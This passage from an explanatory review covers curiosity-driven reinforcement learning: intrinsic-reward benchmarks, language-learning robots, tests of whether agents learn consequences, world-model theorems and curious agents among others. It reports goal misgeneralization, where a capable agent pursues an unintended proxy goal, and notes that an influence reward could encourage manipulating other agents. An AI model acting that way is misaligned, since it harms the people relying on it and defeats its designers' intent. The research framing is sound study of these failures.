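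In the walker test too, the competency rewards did poorly when agents learned from images. Keller and colleagues suspect that the estimates of mutual information behind these rewards don't scale well to images. The comparison also put the competency rewards at somewhat of a disadvantage. Skill-learning agents mainly produce skills, but the policies that later learned the tasks could use only the world model and the stored experience. Two of the four empowerment rewards also left out the search for the best distribution over actions, which is part of the definition of empowerment. These results suggest that agents using current competency rewards collect poor data for learning a world model from images, but the tests provide little evidence about the value of the skills.

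In a simulated kitchen with a robot arm, the random-network agent always succeeded with the microwave. No intrinsically motivated agent succeeded with the hinged cabinet, and only one had any success with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts.

### What exploring first can save

Keller and colleagues also measured how fast the agents learned a task once they could practise it. They kept the world model and the stored experience but replaced the actor, the critic and the reward predictor with untrained ones, so that an agent couldn't reuse a policy from its exploration. After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, the agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

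The curious agent therefore needed about a sixth as much practice on the task as an ordinary agent, though this estimate is rough because the two scores and the long learning curve came from slightly different ways of testing. It also leaves out the five million steps of exploration. With those included, the curious agent used 5.5 million steps to do what an ordinary agent could do in 3.1 million. If it needed equally little practice on a second task in the same world, the totals would be about equal, at 6.0 and 6.2 million, and from the third task onwards the curious agent would need clearly fewer steps overall. Exploring without a task therefore makes sense for an agent that will face several tasks in the same world.

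Keller and colleagues attribute the success of Never Give Up to its two records of novelty, which they think supplement the world model's own memory. This is plausible, but their version of the method weakens the explanation, because the exploring policy trains on imagined sequences of 15 steps and the short-term record covers only the steps imagined so far in each sequence. In the original method, that record covered a whole episode.

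### Simple rewards, elaborate rewards

Many of the 24 rewards are refined versions of others. The table gives the average gain over an agent that started from scratch, as a percentage of the task-trained score. It covers the walker with body sensors, the walker with images, and Craftax, each with all three kinds of latent state.

| Simpler reward | Gain | More elaborate relatives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
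| Prediction error in the model's own latent state | 17.7 | Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 12.8 |
| | | C-TeC (distance to a future state) | 0.8 |
| Disagreement, as in Plan2Explore | 19.8 | MAX | 18.0 |
| | | Conditional Information Gain | 10.7 |
| Random network | 20.1 | Never Give Up | 23.8 |
| APT (distance to similar stored states) | −1.7 | Proto-RL (distance in features grouped around prototypes) | 25.8 |

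The Intrinsic Curiosity Module did worse than the plain prediction error it was meant to improve on, perhaps because a good world model already filters out much of what the module's special features would remove. Conditional Information Gain also did worse than simple disagreement, although Joseph and colleagues had found that it explored better than Plan2Explore in most of their tests. Both findings can be right, since Joseph and colleagues measured what the agents reached or solved while exploring, and Keller and colleagues measured how useful the resulting model was for a task. But added complexity clearly helped in the last two comparisons, so simpler methods aren't reliably better. Keller and colleagues caution that the related methods differ in their features and settings as well as in complexity.

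Proto-RL, an entropy reward, has the highest figure in the table. But the curiosity family ranked first overall, scoring 83 compared with 65 for entropy and 53 for competency, where 100 would mean finishing first in every test. Each family's score came from its best four members, chosen on the same results. Curiosity had nine candidates and entropy only four, so entropy's score included its weakest. The ranking is fair evidence that several curiosity rewards work well, but weaker evidence that curiosity works better than entropy.

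### Too much imagination

If a world model is good, more practice in it should help. Keller and colleagues tested this by giving agents 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 rounds of training in imagination before they practised the task for real. For the walker, more imagined training improved performance both at the start and after real practice. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 rounds improved the agents' first attempts but made them worse at learning from the practice that followed. Going to 500,000 rounds did not improve first attempts further and made later learning much worse.

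They attribute this to the model, which had learned the familiar parts of the game but not the steps that lead further. An agent that trains in such a model for a long time becomes very good at a small version of the game and settles on what works there. Unlike the others, the policies with 500,000 rounds had trained throughout the exploration phase, while the world model was still changing. That doesn't affect the comparison between 5,000 and 50,000 rounds. But some of the harm might come from the actor rather than the model, because a policy with more training may try fewer unusual actions and so find less when it starts to practise for real.

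All of these experiments took place in simulation. A real robot acting ten times a second would need about 28 hours to take a million steps, and it would have to survive every fall. Keller and colleagues have not yet shown whether models built by curious exploration in a simulator speed up learning on real robots, but they propose testing this.

### Robots that learn commands

The agents in these tests received their tasks as reward functions. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) instead gave a simulated robot three-part commands, such as "push red cube". *Science Advances* published the study in July 2026. The researchers, at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), wanted to know how a learner comes to understand combinations of words it has never heard together.

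The robot has two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands. Each robot trained on 60 of them, and the researchers kept the other 120 for testing. In each attempt, the robot faced two objects and had 30 steps to carry out a command. Whenever it achieved any of the possible goals, a second voice named what it had done, even if the command had been for something else.

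The robot received two intrinsic rewards on top of the one for obeying:

r = r_ext + η · D_KL[ description after seeing o_t ‖ description predicted beforehand ] + α · H(π)

The middle term, the curiosity reward, measures how far the observation *o_t* moved the model's description of the present from what it had predicted. The last term rewards the policy π for acting unpredictably. The world model learns to reduce the curiosity term while the policy learns to increase it, so the robot has to keep finding new situations that the model predicts poorly.

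This curiosity reward has the same weakness as the reward for Mantiuk and colleagues' information-gain agent, but the robot's arena doesn't seem to contain anything like the randomly moving walls that trapped that agent. The policy also trains on real episodes rather than imagined ones, so the robot is rewarded only for surprises it has already encountered.

After 60,000 attempts, the curious robots carried out 85.1% of the untaught commands, compared with 41% for robots without the curiosity term. The difference is mostly in speed, since the incurious robots reached 80.8% when Tinker and colleagues let them continue to 120,000 attempts. In OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, Tinker says the curious robots needed half the time. He also describes "what appears to be a genuine understanding of language", which is too strong a description for 17 words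 in a fixed order.

Robots that were curious about vision, touch and movement did better than incurious ones, and adding curiosity about the second voice helped further. This makes sense because a robot can earn that part of the bonus by doing something whose name it didn't expect to hear, which rewards it for trying different goals and learning what they are called. The groups differed only in curiosity, so the experiment doesn't show what the reward for unpredictable actions contributed.

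With a smaller vocabulary, which allowed 48 commands instead of 180, success on the untaught ones fell to 29%. Tinker and colleagues conclude that a richer set of combinations helps the robot generalise. But they always trained on a third of the commands, so the robots with the small vocabulary learned from 16 examples instead of 60, and the experiment can't separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of the number of examples.

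The best evidence that the robots had learned consequences comes from a smaller test, in which the researchers showed a fully trained robot only the first moment of an attempt and then fed it its own predictions as if they were real observations. The robot was told to touch the top of a yellow pillar, and it succeeded. When tested halfway through training, the same robot wandered off and predicted an object that wasn't there. This is one example and not a success rate, but it shows that the finished model could predict the results of the robot's movements well enough to guide a whole action.

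### Learning the exceptions

In a final experiment, Tinker and colleagues swapped two commands. The robot had to go near the green pole to earn the reward for "watch magenta pillar", and vice versa. Nine of ten robots got better at these two commands, then worse, then better again. Children follow a similar U-shaped curve when they say "went", later change to "goed", and eventually return to "went".

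The robots' internal descriptions of the commands suggest why. Halfway through training, a robot placed "watch magenta pillar" among the other "watch" commands, so it was applying a general rule to an exception. By the end it had moved the command next to the "be near" group. When the researchers ran ten robots without the swap, all improved steadily on the same two commands.

At the end of training, the robots succeeded on 83% of taught commands, 74% of untaught ones and 51% of the exceptions. Success on the exceptions ranged from 5% to 90% across robots. Some robots never stopped applying the rule to the exceptions, even though they had explored the same kind of world with the same curiosity. The curve also doesn't seem to depend on curiosity. Tinker and colleagues note that it appeared in the 1980s in neural networks learning English past tenses, which had no body to explore with and no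 reward for surprise.

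## Tests of whether an agent has learned consequences

The robots that kept applying a general rule to its exceptions still did well on most commands, so their average score gave little hint of what they had got wrong. Any agent that practises a task for long enough can score well by storing what paid. To find out whether it has also learned what its actions bring about, researchers change something after training and see how the agent copes. What they can conclude depends on what they change:

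| Change | Example in the corridor | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | Water starts to pay instead of food | The agent stored only what each door paid |
| The dynamics | Someone swaps the rooms and tells the agent | The agent stored only where its old habits led |
| The difficulty | Someone props the food door open | The agent relied on details of the harder version |
| The combination | "Get water, then food", after practising each alone | The agent stored a separate routine for each task |
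| A correlation | Someone repaints the food door, which had always been blue | The agent relied on a cue that only accompanied the cause |

As with the gauge on the wall, a pass counts only if the agent has never practised the changed version.

### Rats that learned without food

Psychologists used such tests on animals long before anyone built a learning program. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats in a maze once a day. Rats that found food at the end every day made fewer and fewer wrong turns, while rats that never found any improved little. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. Almost at once, these rats made about as few wrong turns as those that had found food from the start. They had learned the layout while wandering but had no reason to show it until there was food. Tolman called this latent learning. Researchers test a curious agent in much the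 same way when they let it explore without a task and then give it one.

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal has learned the consequences of an action by making the reward worthless after training. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the rats ill after they ate the pellets somewhere else. When returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, these rats pressed less than others did. Pressing the lever had never made them ill, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing, which suggests that pressing had become a habit.

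### The same test for machines

*The LoCA Regret* (2020), by Harm van Seijen and colleagues, adapted this kind of test to reinforcement learning. LoCA is short for "local change adaptation". *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), by Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, simplified the test. The simplified version has two end points, worth 4 and 2. Once the agent enters a zone around the end point worth 4, it can't leave until the attempt ends.

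In one test, the environment contains two rewards, worth 4 and 2. The agent first trains from starting points all over the environment and learns to head for the 4. The researchers then cut that reward to 1 and start every attempt inside a zone around it, so the agent sees the new reward but nothing outside the zone. Finally, they test the agent from starting points all over the environment. It should now head for the 2, but it can only work this out by combining the new reward with what it remembers of places it hasn't visited since the change.

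Wan and colleagues tried this on three simple agents that kept their world models in tables. All three did equally well before the change, but only one adapted. Two of the agents, including the successful one, had models that predicted a single step ahead, but they used them differently. At each step, the successful agent used its model to update the stored value of a randomly chosen state. The other updated only the value of the state it was in, so while it was in the zone, its values for states outside never changed. The third agent predicted two steps ahead from a single action, so its predictions were based on what it used to do after that action.

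A model-free agent outscored both of the model-based agents that failed, so having a world model put those two at a disadvantage in this test. The model-free agent kept walking to the place it had previously preferred and collected a reward of 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, earlier relatives of DreamerV3 that learn from images, on a simulated arm with two targets. Both adapted poorly, as MuZero had in van Seijen and colleagues' tests. Agents built on neural networks face an extra difficulty because training on old experience makes them relearn the old reward, but discarding it may make them forget the rest of the environment. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes a store of experience that forgets only locally.

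These results suggest that the tests in the previous section were a little lenient. Plan2Explore and the agents from Keller and colleagues trained a new policy inside the model before the test. Their success shows that the model contained the right information, but not that an agent with a settled policy would have used it.

### When the world changes

An agent can also pass a reward test without a model of what each action does. In 1993 Peter Dayan described the successor representation, which stores how often the agent expects to visit each state under its current policy. To evaluate a new reward, the agent multiplies those expected visits by the reward each state now gives, in one calculation and without planning. But if someone blocks a passage, every stored count that depended on the passage is wrong, and the agent has to relearn those counts by moving through the environment again.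 An agent with a one-step model only has to correct its entry for the passage.

Changing the dynamics tests something that changing the reward doesn't. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) notes that the original LoCA test covers only deterministic rewards and unchanging dynamics, and proposes two harder versions, one with random rewards and one in which the transitions also change. No agent can foresee an unannounced change, so a fair test has to announce it, let the agent see part of it, or measure how quickly the agent recovers.

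### What a general agent must know

Researchers can't test every possible change. It would help to know whether success on a wide range of tasks is enough to show that an agent knows the consequences of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that it is, under these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
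- The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy, which takes a goal as input.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest one.
- On every goal up to depth *n*, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. The shortfall δ is a form of regret.

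Anyone who can query such an agent's policy can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with a probability of 0.7, a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.068. A much worse agent, with a δ of 0.9, must encode the probability to within the same error if it achieves that δ at a depth of 901.

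The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose that pulling a lever turns on a lamp with probability 0.7. The questioner asks the agent to pull the lever 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, lighting the lamp at most *r* times or lighting it more than *r* times. The agent's actions show which goal it is pursuing. When *r* is 69, "more than *r*" has the better odds, at about 55%. When *r* is 70, "at most *r*" has the better odds, at about 54%. An optimal agent switches goals between these two values, so the questioner can infer that the probability is about 0.7 without watching the lamp or looking inside the agent. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact.

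The bound is weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the same agent with a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1 can be wrong by 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. It could treat the event as impossible and still count as general, which matters if the event is dangerous, such as a rotten floor giving way.

The theorem's guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal at every one-step goal whatever the transition probabilities are, so we can infer nothing about them from its policy. To reach food in one step, an agent needs to know which door is more likely to lead to it, but not how likely. The agent with the gauge is in this position.

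A short list of rules can stand in for knowledge of the world, but a list complete enough to handle every deep goal contains the transition probabilities in another form. Richens and colleagues' discussion heading "No model-free path to general agents" could mislead, because the theorem allows for an agent that trained without an explicit model. It proves only that the agent's finished policy encodes one. They also say this doesn't mean the agent uses the model to plan.

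Real agents rarely meet a bound on every goal, so the method was also tested on agents that failed some goals completely, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but an environment with 20 states is very small.

### Weaker assumptions, narrower knowledge

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops several of the assumptions. The agent may act at random, see only part of the state and fail some tasks badly, as long as its regret is low on average. Each test is a bet on whether something will happen if the agent carries out certain actions. The regret is:

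δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

Here *w* is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet, and *m* is how far the true chance is from 50%. If an outcome has a 90% chance, *m* is 0.4, and an agent that bets against it one time in ten has a regret of about 0.089. If the chance is 51%, an agent that always bets the wrong way has a regret of only about 0.039. An agent must therefore learn the clear differences to achieve low regret, but it can ignore the close calls.

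An agent that can't see everything also needs memory to achieve low regret. Suppose the corridor looks the same every morning, but on some nights the agent hears someone swap the rooms. An agent that doesn't remember the noise will make the same bet on both kinds of morning and lose on one of them. Recovering the exact probabilities is also harder than when the agent sees everything. Simple bets reveal only which outcome is more likely, so the questioner has to offer the same bet against lotteries with different odds. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), by Santiago Cifuentes, extends the original theorem in a similar direction and shows that less general agents already contain enough information to reconstruct the environment.

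A policy can reveal what happens if the agent takes an action, but Nayebi also proves that in general it can't reveal what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. If a stiff door opens half the time when pushed and half the time when kicked, an agent may know both odds exactly and still not know whether a kick would have opened the door when a push just failed. Questions of blame and regret often depend on knowing this.

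An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), covers changes to the environment itself. It shows that an agent which adapts to a large enough set of interventions must have learned which variables cause which. Suppose an agent looks at a barometer to decide whether to take an umbrella. Someone might force the needle to "storm", or change the weather without touching the needle. If the agent knows what has changed and still chooses well in all such cases, it must have learned that the weather moves the needle and not the other way round. The proof mixes interventions in varying proportions and finds the mixtures at which the best decision changes. These mixtures reveal the causal structure exactly for an optimal agent and approximately for one with small regret.

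This theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the rain, but most reinforcement learners change the world they act in, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems together that adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

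These theorems do not depend on curiosity. An agent that learned thousands of varied tasks for extrinsic reward must encode the consequences of its actions, just as one that explored for its own sake must. Advocates of curiosity are therefore right that general competence requires this knowledge, but the proofs also show that curiosity is not its only source. Curiosity might still take less work than designing thousands of tasks. Nayebi notes that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never require, and most trained agents have had only a few goals.

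### Easier games, worse scores

Agents with a single goal can learn much narrower things. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on Atari games and made the games easier. They overwrote parts of the games' memory to stop the cars in *Freeway*, remove the monkeys and coconuts in *Kangaroo* or change an object's colour. An agent that understood the original game might still fail at a harder version, but it should be able to play an easier one.

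In *Pong*, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from its opponent's position instead of from the ball itself. When researchers hid the opponent's paddle or made it stand still after returning the ball, the agents played worse. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agents hadn't revealed this reliance on the opponent, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that tracked the ball.

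Every type of agent did worse on the changed versions across 17 games. The researchers then compared agents with about 130 people on 15 games, each with one change. People's scores rose in 13 of the games and fell in *Bank Heist* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. IMPALA, one of the more robust agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels handled colour changes well but failed on most gameplay changes.

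The comparison with people puts the agents at a disadvantage. People had practised for only 10 to 15 minutes before the first evaluation, so they were probably still improving, and they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the new version. The agents had trained on 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play, and learned nothing more during the test. The researchers also chose the 15 games partly because most agents did worse on them. The *Pong* result doesn't depend on the comparison with people or the choice of games, and it is the best evidence of a shortcut.

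A more important limit is that the tested agents were all model-free and had no curiosity bonus, so the study did not test whether a curious agent with a world model would notice the ball.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Having a world model doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because a model can make excellent predictions for the wrong reasons. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

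They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, although a model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have predicted the force easily, since it depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described the predictions, they got a different and nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

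Similar models of the board game *Othello* suggest why. After further training to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, they often produced a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the correct one. Their original training had required them only to predict the next move, not to distinguish between boards with the same legal moves, which illustrates Nayebi's point about untested distinctions.

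Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the transformer's design was to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together, and it never fully did. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. The network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve, and its internal representations came to include the gravitational force.

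Transformers can learn the force law, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that they have. Liu and colleagues knew how far back to let the network look because, in Newton's mechanics, the next position depends only on the last two. A researcher studying an unknown system wouldn't know this. Neither study involved an agent that acts, so both concern how the world works rather than how an agent's actions change it.

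### Competent at the wrong thing

An agent may also understand its surroundings well enough and still pursue something its designer didn't want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, named this failure. Their best-known example is *CoinRun*, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the far right.

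In training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. *CoinRun* (2023) formalises this as an agent behaving in both training and testing as if it were maximising some other reward R′, which looks the same as maximising the intended reward R only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, adds the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, an agent that couldn't reach the coin might seem to have the wrong goal.

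Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. Later remedies focus on the reward. *CoinRun* has the agent learn several hypotheses about what the reward is for, and *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses feedback from a language model.

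### Three failures, and what exploration can do about them

An agent may fail these tests because its model of the world is wrong, because its policy ignores a correct model, or because it uses a correct model to pursue the wrong goal. All three failures can produce the same bad score, but a researcher can separate them by training a new policy inside the agent's world model with the intended reward. If the new policy also fails in the real environment, the model is probably wrong. If it succeeds where the old one failed, the old policy either ignored the model or used it to pursue another goal. An agent that ignores its model tends to dither or repeat old habits, while one with the wrong goal works efficiently toward a different outcome. These failures are harder to distinguish in a model-free agent, which has no separate model in which to train a new policy.

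More exploration can correct a wrong model when the agent lacks experience that it could get. An agent that never opened the right door only needs to open it, while the agents in Craftax would first have to complete a long chain of steps. Exploration doesn't help much when the model can't make good use of the experience it already has. The orbit predictor was trained on 20 billion tokens, and a different design eventually helped.

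Exploration does little to improve a policy that doesn't use the agent's model. The model of Wan and colleagues' failing agent already included the locations of both rewards. The agent needed to use this information to update its stored values, which takes computation but no new experience. It recovered once it could start from anywhere again, but only by revisiting places, as a model-free agent would. Many curious agents risk the same failure because they use their predictor only to calculate the curiosity bonus.

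Exploration can correct an agent's wrong goal only if the agent can reach a situation where pursuing that goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one. If the coin is at the far right of every training level, the agent cannot find such a situation by exploring, and the designer has to vary the levels. An agent rewarded only for curiosity never learns that the coin earns a reward. Exploration can even do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, points out that when an agent plans with a biased estimate of the reward, improving its predictions of what will happen may increase goal misgeneralisation, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

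## Curious agents in the company of others

The agents in the tests so far mostly explored alone. Other agents are harder to predict than doors and walls, and they change as they learn, so they should interest a curious agent. The fourth claim was that curiosity leads to cooperation when other agents are present, and the best-known result that seems to support it comes from a video game.

### A rally in *Pong*

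In *Pong*, two players bat a ball back and forth, and one scores when the other misses. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* used curiosity to train both players and gave no reward for scoring. The rallies grew longer during training. Eventually they lasted so long that the emulator failed, cycling through random background colours and no longer responding to the players.

In the paddle game covered by The Next Web's *Researchers gave AI curiosity and it played video games all day*, the two paddles shared the early layers of one network, and the researchers treated each pair of moves as a single action. As they put it, "the agent is playing both sides". The article described two bots that gave up the match and "decided to see how many volleys they could achieve together", but there was no separate partner for the agent to care about.

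The bonus is enough to explain the long rallies. A miss sends the ball back to a starting position the world model has been trained on many times, while a long rally presumably keeps producing new combinations of angles and positions. Two entirely separate players would each have reason to keep the ball in play for their own bonus. If a partner's miss had been the most surprising event in the game, the same reward would have favoured causing one.

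### An infant and a flock

Two later studies placed curious agents with others that were really separate from them. Both studies are old now, and their agents are simple by current standards.

In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) put a simulated infant in a room with two balls and a caregiver. The infant could move around and swing its arms. If it faced something and held an arm straight out for five time steps, the caregiver treated this as pointing and started a game. Pointing at the caregiver started hide-and-seek, pointing at the pink ball made the caregiver roll it to the infant, and pointing at the green ball made the caregiver throw it around the room. Otherwise the caregiver only watched. The infant had to discover all this for itself, and it earned no reward for playing.

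| Infant's reward | Episodes in which it started a game |
|---|---|
| Random-network bonus | 91% |
| Disagreement among models | 87% |
| Prediction error | 73% |
| Learning progress (compared with a recent model) | 42% |
| None (random actions) | 39% |
| Learning progress (compared with an average of past models) | 14% |

Two of the bonuses produced more than twice the rate seen with random play, which is good evidence that curiosity can lead an agent to social responses without any social reward. But the learning-progress bonus, one of the remedies for the noisy-TV problem, did little or nothing to help. The infant rewarded for prediction error usually asked for the pink ball and then spent most of its time knocking it back and forth between its arms, because its model never learned to predict the bounces.

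In a second experiment, the caregiver responded to pointing in 1% to 99% of episodes. With attentive caregivers, the infants' world models became much better at predicting lively scenes with moving balls and a moving caregiver, and only slightly worse at predicting how the balls and caregiver behave in quiet scenes. But the caregiver followed a fixed script and had no aims that the infant could help or frustrate. The infant learned which gesture produces which result, much as it might learn what a light switch does.

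In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) raised ten agents with bodies modelled on newborn birds together. Each agent learned from its own camera, and its reward was the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's bonus minus a small penalty for moving. To measure grouping, they divided the average distance to the nearest neighbour by the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random. A value of 1 means no grouping, and lower values mean tighter groups.

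After training in a plain white room, the agents scored 0.22, compared with about 0.85 for agents that moved at random. In a more realistic field with grass and trees, they scored 0.40, while agents raised alone scored 1.19 when placed together. Cutting the weight of the curiosity reward to a tenth of its usual value stopped the grouping.

Lee and colleagues had expected the birds to group because groupmates were the least predictable things around. If so, each bird watches the others for the same reason that another agent watches a noisy television. The birds had no task to cooperate on. The researchers switched off learning before the test because an agent that kept learning would keep looking for the unpredictable. The grouping in the test was therefore a habit left over from curiosity, in effect a learned rule to approach things that look like groupmates.

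### When each agent picks its own goal

Curiosity can also hinder cooperation. Suppose two robots explore an office by setting their own goals, and one goal is to move a table that takes both of them to lift. If one robot tries to lift the table while the other practises opening drawers, the first will fail however well it lifts.

Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022), in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, studied two agents in a room with six landmarks. Of the 21 possible goals, six required an agent to reach one landmark, and fifteen were cooperative, requiring the pair to reach two landmarks between them. If each agent picks a goal at random, the chance that both pick the same cooperative goal is 15/441, or about 3.4%. Some different goals are compatible, but many pairs of goals can't both be met.

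In the test, the researchers gave both agents the same goal. Agents that had chosen their goals independently during training earned an average reward of 0.828, while agents that had always received a common goal earned 0.917. Giving them a common goal in only half of the training episodes was enough to reach 0.913.

Nisioti and colleagues showed each agent the other's goal to test whether the independent agents had done worse because they couldn't tell a bad attempt from an impossible one. The agents learned to recognise impossible combinations but did no better in the test, which suggests that the main problem was the number of wasted episodes. Choosing goals by learning progress didn't help either. An agent's success at a cooperative goal depended on what its partner happened to be doing, so its estimates of its own progress were mostly noise.

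The remedy was a short exchange before each episode. One agent, chosen at random as leader, picks a goal *g* and sends one of 30 messages *m*, which have no meaning at first. The follower then chooses its own goal in response. Each agent keeps a table C(*g*, *m*) of the reward it has come to expect when it pairs that goal with that message, and updates it after each batch of episodes:

C(g, m) ← 0.9 · C(g, m) + 0.1 · (average reward with g and m)

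The leader chooses a message from the row for its goal, and the follower chooses a goal from the column for that message. If message 7 happens to lead both agents to the same pair of landmarks, both earn a reward and raise their entries for message 7, which makes them more likely to use it the same way again. Agents using this exchange earned 0.914 in the test, about as much as those that always received a common goal, even though each maximised only its own reward.

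The agents didn't always end up with the same goal. When cooperative goals gave four times as much reward as individual ones, a follower sometimes responded to a leader's individual goal by choosing a cooperative goal that included it. Nisioti and colleagues compare this to hearing that your housemate is buying pasta and deciding to buy the sauce.

The study's designers gave the two agents a message channel, the roles of leader and follower, and a shared list of goals. The agents' curiosity was also minimal, since they drew goals at random. The summary of ECOCURL, the research project that partly funded the study, is therefore a bit generous in saying that communication "naturally" resolves the tension between curiosity and cooperation.

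Agents with a common goal must still settle which of them goes to which landmark. Agents trained with common goals mostly did this by habit, with each going to its own preferred landmark 92% of the time, compared with 72% for the independent agents. Like the habit of the two agents sharing the corridor, this may fail with a partner they haven't trained with.

### Influence and predictability

Designers can also write an interest in other agents into the reward. Natasha Jaques and colleagues did this in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which rewards an agent *k* for changing what another agent *j* does:

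r = α · r_ext + β · D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

The first is the probability of *j*'s next action given what *k* actually did. For the second, the algorithm swaps in other actions *k* might have taken and averages *j*'s responses, weighting each by how likely *k* was to take the action. If *j* would have done the same thing anyway, the two probabilities are equal and the influence reward is zero.

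For example, suppose that *j* goes left 90% of the time when *k* shouts and 10% of the time when *k* is silent, and that *k* shouts half the time. Overall, *j* goes left half the time, so *k* receives a reward of 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, for shouting. In the basic version, the algorithm needs access to *j*'s policy during training, and the agents being influenced can't receive the influence reward.

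The formula doesn't include what happens to *j* afterwards. A warning and a threat earn the same reward if they change *j*'s behaviour equally, so this reward could directly encourage manipulation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) similarly notes that the agent earns the reward whether or not its influence benefits anyone.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, instead reward an agent *i* for doing what its neighbours expect:

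r_int = −(1/|N(i)|) · Σ_j ‖ o′ᵢⱼ − f_i(oᵢⱼ, a_i) ‖

N(*i*) is the set of agents that *i* can see, including itself. The observation *oᵢⱼ* is the part of *i*'s view that *j* can also see, and *o′ᵢⱼ* is the same part one step later. Ideally the model would be *j*'s, but *i* has no access to it and uses its own, *f_i*, instead. The agent therefore gets a higher reward when its own model predicts the visible results of its actions well.

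This reward is a curiosity bonus with the sign reversed, since the agent tries to reduce the prediction error averaged over its neighbours. Ma and colleagues compared it with several rewards, including one where the agent tries to increase that same error. They tested both on tasks where a team has to spread out and occupy as many goal locations as possible while each agent sees only what is nearby. "Own view" rewards used only the agent's own observation, and "team view" rewards also used its neighbours' observations.

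| Team | Task reward only | Curiosity, own view | Curiosity, team view | Alignment, own view | Alignment, team view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 identical agents | 139 | 134 | 125 | 156 | 141 |
| 5 identical agents | 460 | 458 | 497 | 498 | 489 |
| 4 agents of two kinds | 284 | 286 | 262 | 292 | 312 |
| 6 agents of two kinds | 617 | 703 | 695 | 647 | 639 |

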